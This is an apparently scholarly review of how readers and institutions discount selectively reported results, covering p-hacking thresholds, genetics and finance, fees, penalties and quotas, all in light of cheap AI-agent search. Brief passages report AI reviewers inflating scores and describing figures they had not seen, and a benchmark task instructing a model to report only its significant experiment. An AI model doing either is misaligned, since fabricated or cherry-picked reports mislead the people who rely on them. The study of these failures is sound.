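McCloskey and Michaillat (2020), in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, recommend a fairly modest increase in the critical value, the level a test statistic must exceed to count as significant. At the 5% level, they would raise it from 1.96 to 2.57 for a two-sided test and from 1.65 to 2.31 for a one-sided test.

McCloskey and Michaillat object that earlier corrections take the number of tests as fixed. A statistician who sees researchers running three tests might set a significance threshold that is right for three, but researchers would respond by running more. McCloskey and Michaillat look for a threshold that is still right after researchers respond to it.

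In their model, a researcher collects one new dataset after another, runs the same test on each and reports the best result. She stops at the first significant one. The only thing that can stop her earlier is a deadline that arrives at random, such as losing funding or a co-author, or another team publishing first. Let g be the chance that she completes the next test before the deadline, and s the chance that a single test of a false claim is significant. If she completes at least one test, the chance that she ends up with a significant result for a false claim is

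$$\frac{s}{1-g(1-s)}.$$

McCloskey and Michaillat choose the critical value at which 5% of false claims end up significant. They estimate g from records of what happened to studies in medicine and the social sciences, and their results correspond to a g of about 0.8. With that g, about 21% of false claims would end up significant at the usual critical value. Reducing that share to 5% requires a significance level, s, of about 1%, so their rule of thumb is to divide the usual significance level by five.

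A stricter threshold restores roughly the evidence that a single honest test would provide. With a prior of 0.1 and 80% power at the usual one-sided threshold, a receiver who sees a significant result from one honest test should assign the claim a probability of 64%. If the researcher searches until the deadline and the threshold stays the same, that probability falls to 34%. With the stricter threshold, it is 66%. The stricter threshold does not screen out many true claims, because researchers with true claims also get repeated tries.

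A stricter threshold works in this model because it can barely lengthen the search. The average number of tests rises from 4.2 to 4.8 under the stricter threshold, and with g at 0.8, it could not exceed 5 even if no result were good enough. Fishman and Sekeres's researcher can keep going as long as the prize justifies the cost, so a stricter threshold gives her a reason to run many more tests. McCloskey and Michaillat report that adding a research cost to their own model leaves the results unchanged. The deadline could also represent limited budget or stamina, provided that the limit is set from outside.

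The rule of dividing by five therefore depends on how many tests fit before the deadline. If an agent completed each step 172 times as fast and deadlines stayed the same, about 89% of false claims would clear the new threshold of 2.57, by the same formula. Journals would have to divide the significance level by about 730, for a two-sided critical value of nearly 4.

But each step in the model requires a new dataset, and agents have done little to speed up the recruitment of patients or customers. The rule may hold up reasonably well for such studies, but it could fail within an afternoon when an agent simulates its samples. McCloskey and Michaillat show that, for re-analyses of one dataset, a threshold designed for independent tests still keeps false positives below the intended rate when the tests are positively correlated. The threshold is then stricter than necessary for a given number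 of tests, but an agent can run far more than five.

### When p-hacking improves the average

A reader estimating the typical size of an effect across many published papers faces a different problem from an editor judging one claim. Cai and colleagues study the reader's problem and find that the discount for p-hacking can even be negative.

In their model, only small adjustments to an existing estimate can have this effect, not repeats of a whole experiment. Adjustments become disproportionately harder as they get larger, so researchers adjust only results that are already close to significant.

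Suppose the true effect is one standard error and journals publish only estimates of at least 1.96 standard errors. Without p-hacking, the average published estimate is 2.49, an exaggeration of 1.49. If every researcher with an estimate between 1.5 and 1.96 p-hacks it up to 1.96, the average falls to 2.25, which removes about a sixth of the exaggeration.

The same nudges make individual claims less trustworthy. If there were no effect, 2.5% of researchers would get an estimate above 1.96 by luck, and nudging raises this to 6.7%. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave out false positives, and they do not present p-hacking as desirable.

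Cai and colleagues estimate that p-hacking may have offset as much as 54% of the bias from selective publication in a 2022 meta-analysis of behavioural nudges, such as changing a default option. In a 2011 meta-analysis of foreign aid and economic growth, they estimate that it made the bias 27% worse. Both estimates compare published papers with a hypothetical literature that has selective publication but no p-hacking, so they depend on assumptions such as a normal distribution of true effects. Cai and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

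Unlike Fishman and Sekeres, or McCloskey and Michaillat, they take the journals' rule as given and do not ask how to improve it. A reader can use their work to decide which way to adjust an average, but not whether to believe a particular paper. Their results also suggest that the two kinds of reader will disagree more as AI agents make small adjustments easier. If researchers in the example could nudge any estimate larger than 1 standard error to significance, the average exaggeration would fall further, from 1.25 to 1.14, while the share of non-existent effects that reach significance would rise from 6.7% to 16%.

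## Do real readers discount as the models predict?

People trust a favourable result less when they know the sender had more results to choose from, but they don't lower their trust enough. The most direct evidence comes from *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), in which 414 paid students played a version of Milgrom's game.

An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow, and each ball in it carried a letter from A to D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds, and in the yellow urn these shares were reversed. The sender saw the urn's colour and N balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver up to K of them. K was 1 or 3, N was equal to K, 10 or 50, and everyone knew both numbers. The receiver then guessed the probability that the urn was red. A higher guess earned the sender more money, and a more accurate guess improved the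 receiver's chance of winning.

If the sender draws only one ball and shows an A, the receiver should believe the urn is red with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82. The average guess was also 0.82. An A that the sender picked from 50 balls is almost no evidence that the urn is red, since a yellow urn yields at least one A 99.5% of the time. But the average guess fell only to 0.64, while a receiver who corrected for selection would guess 0.50 if every sender showed an A whenever possible.

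Some senders were more honest than that, which made an A somewhat more informative. But even given how the senders actually behaved, receivers who saw one ball out of 50 guessed about 10 percentage points too high on average.

The results with three balls on show say more about what happens as search gets cheaper. For messages with the same average grade, the correct guess fell by 31 points when the sender's pool grew from 3 balls to 10, and by another 12 when it grew to 50. Receivers lowered their guesses by 25 points and then by only 3. They seem to have noticed that the sender was selecting, without responding much to how far the selection could go. (With one ball on show, the correct guess did not fall any further between 10 and 50, so that version can't test this.)

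These students had two advantages over someone reading an AI agent's report. They knew N, and after every round they saw all the balls the sender had held. Farina and colleagues fixed N so that a wrong guess about the size of the pool could not explain the students' mistakes. A reader who has to guess the search size can get that wrong too, in addition to making the mistakes the students made.

### Silence and unseen evidence

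Most other experiments don't vary the number of hidden results. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, gave each sender one secret number, which the sender could reveal or withhold. Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, whereas unravelling predicts that only senders with the lowest number stay silent. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would react, so they had good reason to withhold unfavourable numbers.

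Senders in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* revealed more bad news when they could disclose two attributes instead of one, because they expected receivers to be more suspicious of anything missing. But the receivers didn't seem to become more suspicious.

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) studied why people neglect evidence they can't see. A computer drew six numbers between 50 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. After seeing one number, they guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the numbers on their side of 100, adding others only if needed to reach three. Participants knew this rule. In one task they saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, whose average is 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, with an expected value of 70 each, so the best estimate was 110. The median estimate was 120.

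Another group saw the same numbers, plus a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden one. This gave them no extra information, but their median estimate in that task was exactly 110. Across all eight tasks, the 74 participants with hidden numbers made roughly half the error that averaging only the numbers they could see would have produced.

Participants varied widely around that average. About half followed a consistent rule, and 87% of those either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely. Feedback on six earlier tasks did not reduce neglect of the hidden numbers. An on-screen reminder to think about them cut the neglect by about half, which suggests that many participants could make the correction but did not think of it. Neglect was also worse when the visible numbers were harder to average, even though the hidden ones were just as easy to infer. Readers of an agent's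 report with dozens of estimates may therefore be more likely to overlook the estimates it leaves out.

Enke never hid more than two of the six numbers, so we can't tell from his results whether neglect grows with the length of a search. But the split matters for the models, which assume that every receiver is rational. Suppose half of all readers take a favourable result at face value, the other half ignore it, and persuading the first half is worth half the prize. At a 5% false-positive rate, a false claim needs 20 trials on average to produce a favourable result. Running them is worthwhile if the full prize is worth more than 40 trials, even though no rational reader believes the result.

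### Genetics after candidate genes

Testing became cheap in two scientific fields long before AI agents arrived, so their researchers have had decades to learn to discount selective reports, compared with the hour or so that students get in a laboratory.

In the 1990s, geneticists looking for the causes of a disease usually picked a *candidate gene* that seemed biologically relevant and compared how common its variants were in patients and in healthy people. They could also choose the variant, the outcome and the subgroup, and readers generally accepted results with a p-value below 0.05.

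Risch and Merikangas (1996) had already worked out a suitable discount in *The Future of Genetic Studies of Complex Human Diseases*. They imagined a study testing a million variants across the genome and divided 0.05 by a million to get a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. Suppose 100 of a million independent variants affect a disease. At the 5% level, about 50,000 of the variants with no effect would pass by luck, so at most 0.2% of the variants that passed would be real. At 5 × 10⁻⁸, on average 0.05 of the variants with no effect would pass. Even if the test detected only ten of the real variants, 99.5% of the variants that passed would be real.

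A researcher who tests one candidate gene runs far fewer tests, but this helps only if biological knowledge picks out relevant genes much better than chance. If it doesn't, a single honest test at the 5% level is nearly worthless too, because the claim was so unlikely to begin with. Readers of candidate-gene studies therefore needed to allow for both a low prior and hidden trials.

The failures were visible by 2002. *A Comprehensive Review of Genetic Association Studies* (Hirschhorn et al., 2002) found that of 166 reported associations studied at least three times, only six had replicated consistently. Psychiatric geneticists still went on to publish many claims that a gene mattered only in combination with an experience such as childhood abuse. *A Critical Review of the First 10 Years of Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction Research in Psychiatry* (Duncan and Keller, 2011) found that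 96% of first reports of such interactions were significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts. A gap that large is hard to explain unless researchers or journals were holding back first tests that failed.

By about 2007, chips that read hundreds of thousands of variants at once had made a different kind of study affordable. The threshold, the data and the right to choose the test all changed together. A variant now had to reach 5 × 10⁻⁸, a millionfold stricter than before, and journals expected to see it again in a separate sample. Reaching that threshold took many thousands of participants. The researcher also no longer chose which gene to test, because the chip covered the whole genome and the threshold allowed for every variant on it. (The choice of disease or trait was still free.)

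The new rules were strict. *A Mega-Analysis of Genome-Wide Association Studies for Major Depressive Disorder* (2013) compared about 9,200 patients with about 9,500 other people and found no variant that met them. Five years later, Wray and colleagues used more than 135,000 cases and found 44 regions of the genome that did.

Border, Johnson and colleagues (2019) then tested the old findings in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses for Major Depression*. They examined the 18 genes that researchers had studied most often in connection with depression, using samples of between 62,000 and 443,000 people. They found no clear evidence linking any of the well-known variants to depression, alone or in combination with experiences such as trauma. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were.

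Geneticists took about 11 years to move from the 1996 calculation to general use of a genome-wide threshold, and parts of psychiatry took longer. The journal *Behavior Genetics* tightened its policy on candidate-gene papers only in 2012. The threshold is a good example of rational discounting, since it gets stricter as the number of tests grows, but the arithmetic was available years before most readers acted on it. A long run of failed replications, together with a better method they could afford, seems to have persuaded them.

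### Finance after mass testing

Financial economists have had large databases of stock prices since the 1960s, and a computer can quickly check whether a company characteristic, such as size or recent profits, predicted returns. Lo and MacKinlay warned in 1990, in *Data-Snooping Biases in Tests of Financial Asset Pricing Models*, that repeated searches of the same data would produce misleading results, but researchers kept using the usual threshold, a t-statistic of about two.

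Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, counted 316 published predictors and argued that a new one should have a t-statistic above three. A worthless predictor passes the usual threshold about once in 20 independent tries and the higher one about once in 370. The higher threshold is a real obstacle to somebody testing ideas by hand. But the search behind the AI-written finance papers covered about 30,000 candidates, and if all of them were worthless and independent, about 81 would still pass.

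Harvey and colleagues concluded that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false, but their own figures are less conclusive. Their four corrections for multiple testing classed between 80 and 158 of 296 significant predictors as false, and only the strictest correction classed more than half as false.

Later studies differ on how many predictors hold up, largely because they address different questions. Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020), in *Replicating Anomalies*, rebuilt 452 predictors with methods that give less weight to the smallest companies, and 65% fell short of even the usual significance threshold. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing*, followed the original methods more closely and reproduced a significant result for 98% of the 161 predictors that had been clearly significant in the original papers. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023),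 in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, analysed 153 predictors jointly, using data from 93 countries, and estimated a replication rate of about 82%.

A high reproduction rate shows that researchers reported their calculations correctly, but a cherry-picked result reproduces just as well as an honest one. New data are more informative. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 predictors beyond the years the original studies covered. Returns were 26% lower after the original data ended but before publication. If luck had produced all of the original returns, they should have fallen by about 100%. After publication, returns were 58% lower, and McLean and Pontiff attribute the additional fall to investors trading on the research.

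In *The Limits of p-Hacking*, Chen (2021) makes a different argument against the view that the predictors are all spurious. Dozens of published t-statistics exceed six. A worthless predictor reaches that level about once in 500 million independent tries, so finding two dozen that do would take about 12 billion tries. If 10,000 researchers each tried eight predictors a day, they would need about 400 years. The argument is persuasive for research people did by hand, but automated search weakens it for new findings.

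Finance has changed less than genetics, partly because geneticists could recruit more people, while the US stock market has only one history and new data arrive a month at a time. A t-statistic of three has become a common reference point in finance but not a rule for the whole field. Researchers now share more data and code, and often test predictors in other countries or later years, but they still choose which predictor to test and how to measure it.

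The proposal by Harvey and colleagues is closer to rational discounting than what happened in genetics. It started from a count of tests rather than a series of failures, and it tried to allow for unpublished tests. But it came 26 years after Lo and MacKinlay's warning, and many readers still haven't adopted it.

### AI systems as readers

Human reviewers often ignore information about the search even when they have it. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, cites an analysis of 201 articles in PLOS journals. Only 14% had a review that mentioned opening the preregistration, the plan that authors file before they collect data. An AI reviewer could open the preregistration every time.

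So far, researchers have mainly tested whether AI reviewers catch mistakes. This is a different skill from discounting for unreported results, because a selective report may contain no mistakes. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) covers unsupported citations, wrong numbers and contradictions, but leaves out missing controls and whether the experiments were adequate, because these are hard to score objectively. A reviewer could therefore do very well on this benchmark without suspecting that a trial went unreported.

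In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), AI reviewers failed even to detect errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they hadn't been shown. When given the figures, they found fewer errors and gave slightly higher scores, which a sender could exploit by adding charts.

Agents4Science, a conference for papers written mainly by AI, used three AI reviewers and some human ones. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that the AI reviewers noticed when an abstract contradicted the rest of a paper. It also reports that one human reviewer suspected cherry-picking because a submission did not show a complete analysis of its three datasets. In this one anecdote, the reviewer could see that results were missing because the submission disclosed how many there should have been. Readers would have no such clue if an agent never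 mentioned the other datasets.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested this more systematically on papers by AI research systems. Auditors looked for four kinds of flaw, including selecting results after seeing them. With only the paper, they did about as well as chance. They did much better when they also had the code and logs, which let them compare the reported results with all the results the system had produced. Even a more capable reviewer would probably have struggled with the paper alone, because it didn't contain the evidence of selection.

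Some tests make selective reporting much easier to spot than it would be in practice. One task in *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) gives a model the results of 12 experiments and a senior researcher's instruction to report only the significant one (p = 0.031). If none of the 12 effects were real and the experiments were independent, there would be a 31% chance of at least one p-value that low. The task's wording explains the correction for 12 tests and calls the omission selective reporting. An objection therefore shows that the model can recognize selective reporting when it is labeled, but the task doesn't test whether the model would notice that 11 experiments were missing.

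None of these tests holds the reported evidence constant for AI reviewers while varying the number of results behind it, as Farina and colleagues did for students, so we don't know whether an AI reader discounts more or less than a human one.

### Should robustness checks decide what gets published?

An AI reviewer that can't detect selective reporting in a paper could test robustness by rerunning the analysis in many ways, or reject any paper without a preregistration. Hullman objects to using such checks as filters, because good research can fail them and bad research can pass them. She accepts automated checks for plagiarism, fake citations and results that the authors' own code does not reproduce, since a paper that fails one of these is not what it claims to be.

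She objects to robustness checks because readers may treat the share of specifications that support a claim as the probability that the claim is true. Support from 80% of the reasonable specifications doesn't make a claim 80% likely to be true, because the specifications are not a random sample. Somebody chose them, experts disagree about which ones belong, and some may answer a slightly different question. They may also share an error. For example, a machine-learning method whose test questions leaked into its training data can beat its rivals under every specification and in every replication.

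AI tools already encourage this misreading. In an earlier blog post, *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Hullman describes asking Claude Code to reproduce one of her studies and vary the main analytic decisions. It did the work far faster than a graduate student could have, but it summarised the results by how often they were significant, a summary that methodologists warn against.

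Hullman argues that an analysis chosen after seeing the data can still be valid if its stated error rate accounts for how the researcher chose it, and statisticians have several methods for making that adjustment. Strictly requiring preregistration would also penalise exploratory work, including much of machine learning, where researchers make progress by building a benchmark, studying the errors and revising it. These are fair objections to rejecting papers that lack a preregistration, but they are less help to a reader who can't find out how an agent chose its analysis, since nobody can correct for a procedure they don't know.

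Hullman argues that leaving the final decision to people does not solve the problem, because reviewers who are short of time tend to rely too heavily on whatever a tool flags. She also does not expect anyone to build a reviewer that authors cannot game. Authors will run the same checks before they submit, as she already tells her students to do. That is mostly an improvement when authors are honest, but a filter with a fixed pass mark is as vulnerable to a long search as any other fixed standard of evidence.

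She asks the designers of review tools to state what each check is supposed to reveal, which decision it should inform, and under what assumptions it would improve that decision. She tries this with a statistical model fitted to psychology studies. Knowing whether a result was significant, or whether an exact replication had succeeded, improved judgments about whether the effect was large relative to the noise, but not about whether the original study had got the direction of the effect right.

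Fishman and Sekeres's work on editorial screening appears on both sides of her argument. She lists it among the proposals that would make acceptance depend on robustness or preregistration, but also cites it as a useful example of modelling how authors respond to a rule. They do state the assumption she asks for, that true claims pass more of the tests than false ones. We can't tell from the number of passes whether that holds for a particular dataset.

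## Can a price or a limit on trials restore trust?

When readers can't tell how long a sender searched, a journal, regulator or platform can try to make long searches unprofitable or impossible. It can charge senders for each trial, penalize them when a claim turns out to be false, or cap the number of trials. Charges and caps work only if somebody other than the sender can count the trials. Penalties don't require a count, but somebody has to find out later whether the claim was true.

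### Fees that keep false claims out

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, showed how the cost of a trial can deter senders with false claims. Suppose a sender knows whether its claim is true, pays F for one trial, and gains U if the trial succeeds and the receiver accepts. A false claim passes with probability α, so running the trial is worth αU to the sender. It stays out if

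$$\alpha < \frac{F}{U}.$$

A regulator can therefore keep out false claims by setting the false-positive rate just below F/U. Tetenov puts this ratio at around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually comes before a drug's approval. By that measure, the usual 5% rate is stricter than necessary for the average drug. But if a trial costs only 1% of what approval is worth, the false-positive rate has to be 1% or less.

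*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a $10 million trial with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so only companies with effective drugs apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company would gain $40 million on average. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be useless. If the false-positive rate were cut to 0.5%, the company would again lose $5 million on average.

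Bates and colleagues also consider a licence that lets the company earn more when the evidence is stronger. The limit on earnings is the fee multiplied by an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the claim is false. One possible e-value for the trial above is 16 (0.80/0.05) after a favourable result and 0.21 (0.20/0.95) after an unfavourable one. A company that paid $10 million could then earn up to $160 million or $2.1 million, respectively. On average, it would earn $10 million with a useless drug, which only covers the fee, and about $128 million with an effective one.

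*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this to a sender who pays once and can then collect more data for free. In the example, the e-values of successive independent trials multiply, so two favourable results give 256, and one favourable and one unfavourable result give 3.4. The sender can stop whenever it likes, but no stopping rule lets it earn more than the fee, on average, from a false claim. Free trials are therefore harmless under this contract, as long as every trial counts. A sender that can leave out unfavourable results multiplies only the 16s and can reach any reward by running enough trials.

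### What hidden trials do to a fee

Tetenov's argument depends on a second trial costing as much as the first. Suppose instead that the sender pays a fee F once and an AI agent then runs 50 independent trials for free. With a 5% false-positive rate, at least one trial of a false claim succeeds 92% of the time, so the fee would have to exceed 92% of the prize to deter a sender with a false claim. With 200 trials, the chance of at least one success is over 99.99%, so a fee high enough to deter false claims would take almost the whole prize from senders with true claims too.

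In practice, senders often pay even later. A journal charges its submission fee when a paper arrives, after the author has seen the results. The author can therefore abandon failed searches and pay only for successful ones. If a favourable result guarantees acceptance, any fee below U leaves the author a profit.

Private testing has in effect turned a fee for submitting into a fee for being accepted. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, explains why a fee due only on acceptance does little to deter submissions. If acceptance is worth more than the fee and authors lose nothing by waiting for a decision, every author with some chance of acceptance will submit.

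Fourie found that 113 of 500 leading economics journals charged submission fees in July 2026, with a median of $143. If authors had to pay that fee before running one honest test with a 5% false-positive rate, it would deter false claims worth up to $2,860 to them. If they could run 50 hidden trials after paying, it would deter only claims worth less than $155. If they paid only after seeing a favourable result, it would deter only claims worth less than $143.

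Referees may still reject a paper with a favourable result, which makes paying the fee a gamble again. The fee's effect then depends on how well referees recognise weak research. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, models an editor who screens researchers by the scope of their work, which is harder for weaker researchers to imitate. Cheaper research makes imitation easier. In an example with two types of researcher, a submission fee that depends on scope can undo the damage if research is cheap enough to produce. But in Achim's model, review establishes less value in a weaker researcher's work, so the fee can supplement informative reviewing but not replace it.

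A rejected author can also try another journal. Fourie calculates that each paper leads to 1.94 submissions on average if half of rejected authors try again each time and five journals are available. A fee at one journal may therefore only lead authors to submit to another.

### Charging for each trial

A charge on every trial, favourable or not, works much better. Suppose acceptance is worth $10,000 to the sender and each trial has a 5% false-positive rate. A sender with a false claim needs 20 trials on average to get a favourable result, so a charge above $500 per trial makes the search unprofitable, however many results the sender can hide. At 80% power, a sender with a true claim needs only 1.25 trials on average and pays about $625 at a charge of $500 per trial.

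A sender that is unsure whether its claim is true may search a little longer. If it initially puts the probability that the claim is true at 0.3, it tries again after one failure at $700 per trial but not at $1,200. A favourable result is therefore stronger evidence at the higher charge. The charge works by reversing the fall in the cost of a trial. The money goes to somebody else, whereas a demanding standard of evidence makes senders use up resources on extra trials.

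Whether a regulator needs to correct for the number of tests in a study also depends on how costs rise with that number. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, find that no correction is necessary if costs rise in proportion to the number of tests, because ten chances of a false positive then cost ten times as much as one. If all the costs are fixed, extra tests add no cost, and the regulator should use something like a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. An agent reanalysing an expensive dataset is close to the fixed-cost case.

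A charge per trial and a Bonferroni correction both require knowing how many trials were run. A meter accurate enough for billing could also send that count to the receiver, who could then correct for it without anyone being charged.

### Penalties for claims that turn out to be false

Where nobody can count trials, a penalty can depend on what happens to the claim afterwards. Assume the worst case, in which trials are free and every false claim gets accepted. A later check exposes a false claim with probability d, and an exposed sender loses the prize and pays a penalty L. The sender's expected payoff from a false claim is (1 − d)U − dL, so reporting it does not pay if

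$$(1-d)U < dL.$$

If checks expose half of all false claims, the penalty must exceed the prize. It must be more than nine times the prize if they expose 10%, and more than 99 times if they expose 1%. If the sender can keep the prize after exposure, the penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure must exceed the prize (U < dL), which requires slightly larger penalties.

This condition does not depend on the number of trials or their cost, so cheaper trials cannot weaken it. Cheap trials can even help, because a sender that has learned the truth from them will not report a false claim if the penalty is large enough. The receiver can then believe the claims that senders report.

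Checks can also be wrong, which limits how large the penalty can be. Suppose the receiver repeats one in ten accepted studies, using a test with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. This exposes 9.5% of false claims and wrongly rejects 2% of true ones. The penalty must be more than about 9.5 times the prize to deter false claims, and less than 49 times the prize to keep true claims worth reporting. At 20 times the prize, a sender reports a claim only if it thinks the claim has at least a 63% chance of being true.

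For a $10,000 prize, that penalty is $200,000. Many people could not pay it, so it would not fully deter them. It might also discourage a cautious researcher with a true claim. Institutions often use bans instead. According to CERN Courier (2026), the preprint server arXiv can suspend authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they submitted unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist. Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) support the ban but warn that it may be impossible to police at scale. Selective reporting is even harder to police this way, because a cherry-picked but accurate result leaves no such evidence, so d in the condition above is close to zero.

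Penalties are more practical when the true result will soon be known anyway. The company with the subscription offer could withhold it from a random group of customers for a year and pay the analyst's bonus only if the offer saved money. The analyst could still run 200 variants, but would gain nothing by recommending an offer that looked good only by chance, unless it also looked good by chance in the second comparison.

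### Who is priced out

Measures that deter false claims can also deter true ones. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), a company with private beliefs about its drug's effectiveness decides whether to seek approval and how many patients to recruit, paying for each. For any significance threshold, companies do not apply if their drug's effectiveness is below some minimum. A stricter threshold raises this minimum, which can keep out drugs that are better than existing treatments. Hossain and colleagues count these missing drugs as errors by the regulator. Cheap drugs and *orphan drugs*, which treat rare diseases, are most at risk because they bring in little revenue relative to the cost of a trial.

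The $10 million trial shows how this happens. With 80% power, a company that knows its drug works will run the trial if approval is worth more than $12.5 million. Suppose the regulator cuts the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% to deter companies with useless drugs whose approval would be worth $1 billion. If the trial stays the same size and the test is one-sided, power falls to about 46%, and approval must be worth at least $21.5 million to justify the trial. A company with an effective drug whose approval is worth $15 million would no longer run it. A larger trial could restore the power, but it would cost more.

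A similar problem arises with submission fees when AI makes papers easy to produce. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, compares a fee with a quota that leads to the same number of submissions. The more papers each author could submit, the higher the fee must be to match the quota. Suppose a journal has room for two papers per author, and half the authors are twice as sensitive to fees as the rest. Once each author has eight papers to choose from, that fee stops the more sensitive half from submitting anything.

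Those authors don't necessarily have worse papers. Fourie points out that a fee selects the authors who value a submission most, and they may just have more money or more to gain from publishing. Some institutions try to protect people who submit rarely. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (2026) lists a scheme that charges $100 per submission but waives the fee when none of the paper's authors appears on another submission.

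### Limits on submissions

A quota makes authors choose among their own papers without charging them. Since October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month. *The Accounting Review* allows an author eight new submissions in 24 months, and the US National Institutes of Health accepts at most six grant applications a year from each lead researcher.

Lawford shows that under a quota, the average submission improves when authors have more papers to choose from, if they know which of their papers are best. With a quota of two and paper values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average value of a submission is 0.86 when authors choose from ten papers and 0.985 when they choose from 100. There is some evidence that authors do know which of their papers are best. At a major machine-learning conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than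 reviewers' scores did.

A sender that wants acceptance regardless of the truth will submit the papers most likely to be accepted. If the journal's quota is two submissions and the sender has 100 analyses of a worthless offer, it will submit the two that look most impressive by chance. The quota reduces the number of false reports that reach the journal but doesn't limit the number of hidden trials behind each one, so a reader has no more reason to believe the reports that remain.

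Quotas have drawbacks and loopholes. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports simulations of several conference rules. Only a limit of two papers per lead author reduced the reviewing load much, and it also kept out some of the best papers. ICLR, a large AI conference, plans to restrict authors who have not yet published at a major venue. In the simulations, the newest authors made up about 29% of the pool but led 76% of the papers this rule blocked, although they were on average as able as everyone else.

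Lawford notes that co-authors can get around a limit on submitters by taking turns submitting, and that authors can move to platforms without a limit. The journal *California Management Review* introduced a fee in September 2026 after finding that its submission caps were not enough.

### Free trials with a known limit

A cap on the number of trials would limit the search directly. Dai and colleagues show what such a cap can achieve with an example in which the receiver has three options, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. These could be no order, a small order and a large order for a product. The receiver orders nothing if it thinks the product has less than a 1/3 chance of being good, places a small order if the chance is at least 1/3 but below 2/3, and places a large order if it is at least 2/3. The sender runs one public test of its own design and may then run free private tests.

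Suppose the product initially has a 0.2 chance of being good. The sender's best public test passes every good product and half of the bad ones. A pass raises the receiver's belief that the product is good to exactly 1/3, which wins a small order. The product passes 60% of the time, so the sender's average payoff is 1.2, the most it could get by committing to show everything.

After a pass, however, the sender would like to run a perfect test in private. It could reveal a good result to win a large order, or hide a bad one and keep the small order. If the sender is equally likely to have had one private test available or none, and would have revealed a good result, silence lowers the receiver's belief that the product is good from 1/3 to 0.2. The receiver then cancels the small order, even if the sender had no private test to run.

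A known limit on trials removes the suspicion because the sender can use up its private tests on coin tosses and report them all. The receiver's belief then stays at 1/3, and the sender gets its 1.2.

But this does not help the receiver. Suppose a small order gains the receiver 2 if the product is good and loses 1 if it is bad, while a large order gains 3 if it is good and loses 3 if it is bad. These payoffs produce the thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3. At a belief of 1/3, a small order gains the receiver nothing on average, so the receiver does just as well by never ordering. The table compares three public tests, assuming that the receiver takes a pass at face value.

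| Public test | Sender's average payoff | Receiver's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Passes half of bad products | 1.2 | 0 |
| Passes one in eight bad products | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Passes no bad products | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The second test raises the receiver's belief to 2/3, and the receiver places a large order. The sender then has nothing to gain from private tests, so the receiver has no reason to be suspicious. A sender that can't prove it stopped testing may therefore have to choose a more informative public test.

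How much the sender loses depends on how uncertain the receiver is about the limit. A sender with one more private test than another could copy the other's strategy, use the extra test to learn whether the product is good, and reveal the result only if it is. If the other sender had been winning only small orders with good products, the extra test would add 0.2 to the average payoff, because it would raise the payoff from 2 to 3 whenever the product is good. This gain can't keep recurring as the limit rises, since no sender can earn more than 3. Dai and colleagues use this argument to show that if enough different limits are reasonably likely, the sender's payoff falls short of 1.2 by some fixed amount in every equilibrium.

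If the receiver is almost certain of the limit, there is an equilibrium where the sender gets nearly 1.2. But if arbitrarily high limits are possible, however unlikely, there is also an equilibrium where the receiver assumes the worst about anything short of proof. The sender then chooses the perfect public test, which is the best outcome for the receiver. This works only if the sender can run a perfect test in public.

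### Can the sender do as well without a known limit?

Arieli and Stewart seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*. Under general conditions, their sender can do as well as it would with full commitment. But their sender has no public test, and the receiver does not know how many private tests the sender can run.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the receiver adopts it if they believe the chance that it is good is at least 3/4. With commitment, the sender uses a test that passes all good products and a third of bad ones, so the receiver adopts two-thirds of the time. Without commitment, the sender repeats a stricter test as often as it can and shows one pass if it gets any. Suppose each test has the same chance of being the last one available. If the sender can run two tests on average, each test passes 20% of bad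 products. If it can run 100 on average, each test passes only 0.5%.

Taken at face value, a pass would justify a belief of 0.83 that the product is good in the first case and 0.995 in the second. After correcting for the hidden tries, the belief is 0.75 in both cases, because the sender offsets the longer search with a stricter test. The receiver still adopts two-thirds of the time. It gains 1 from adopting a good product and loses 3 from adopting a bad one, so at a belief of 0.75 it only breaks even and gets no value from the evidence. The sender still gets its full payoff.

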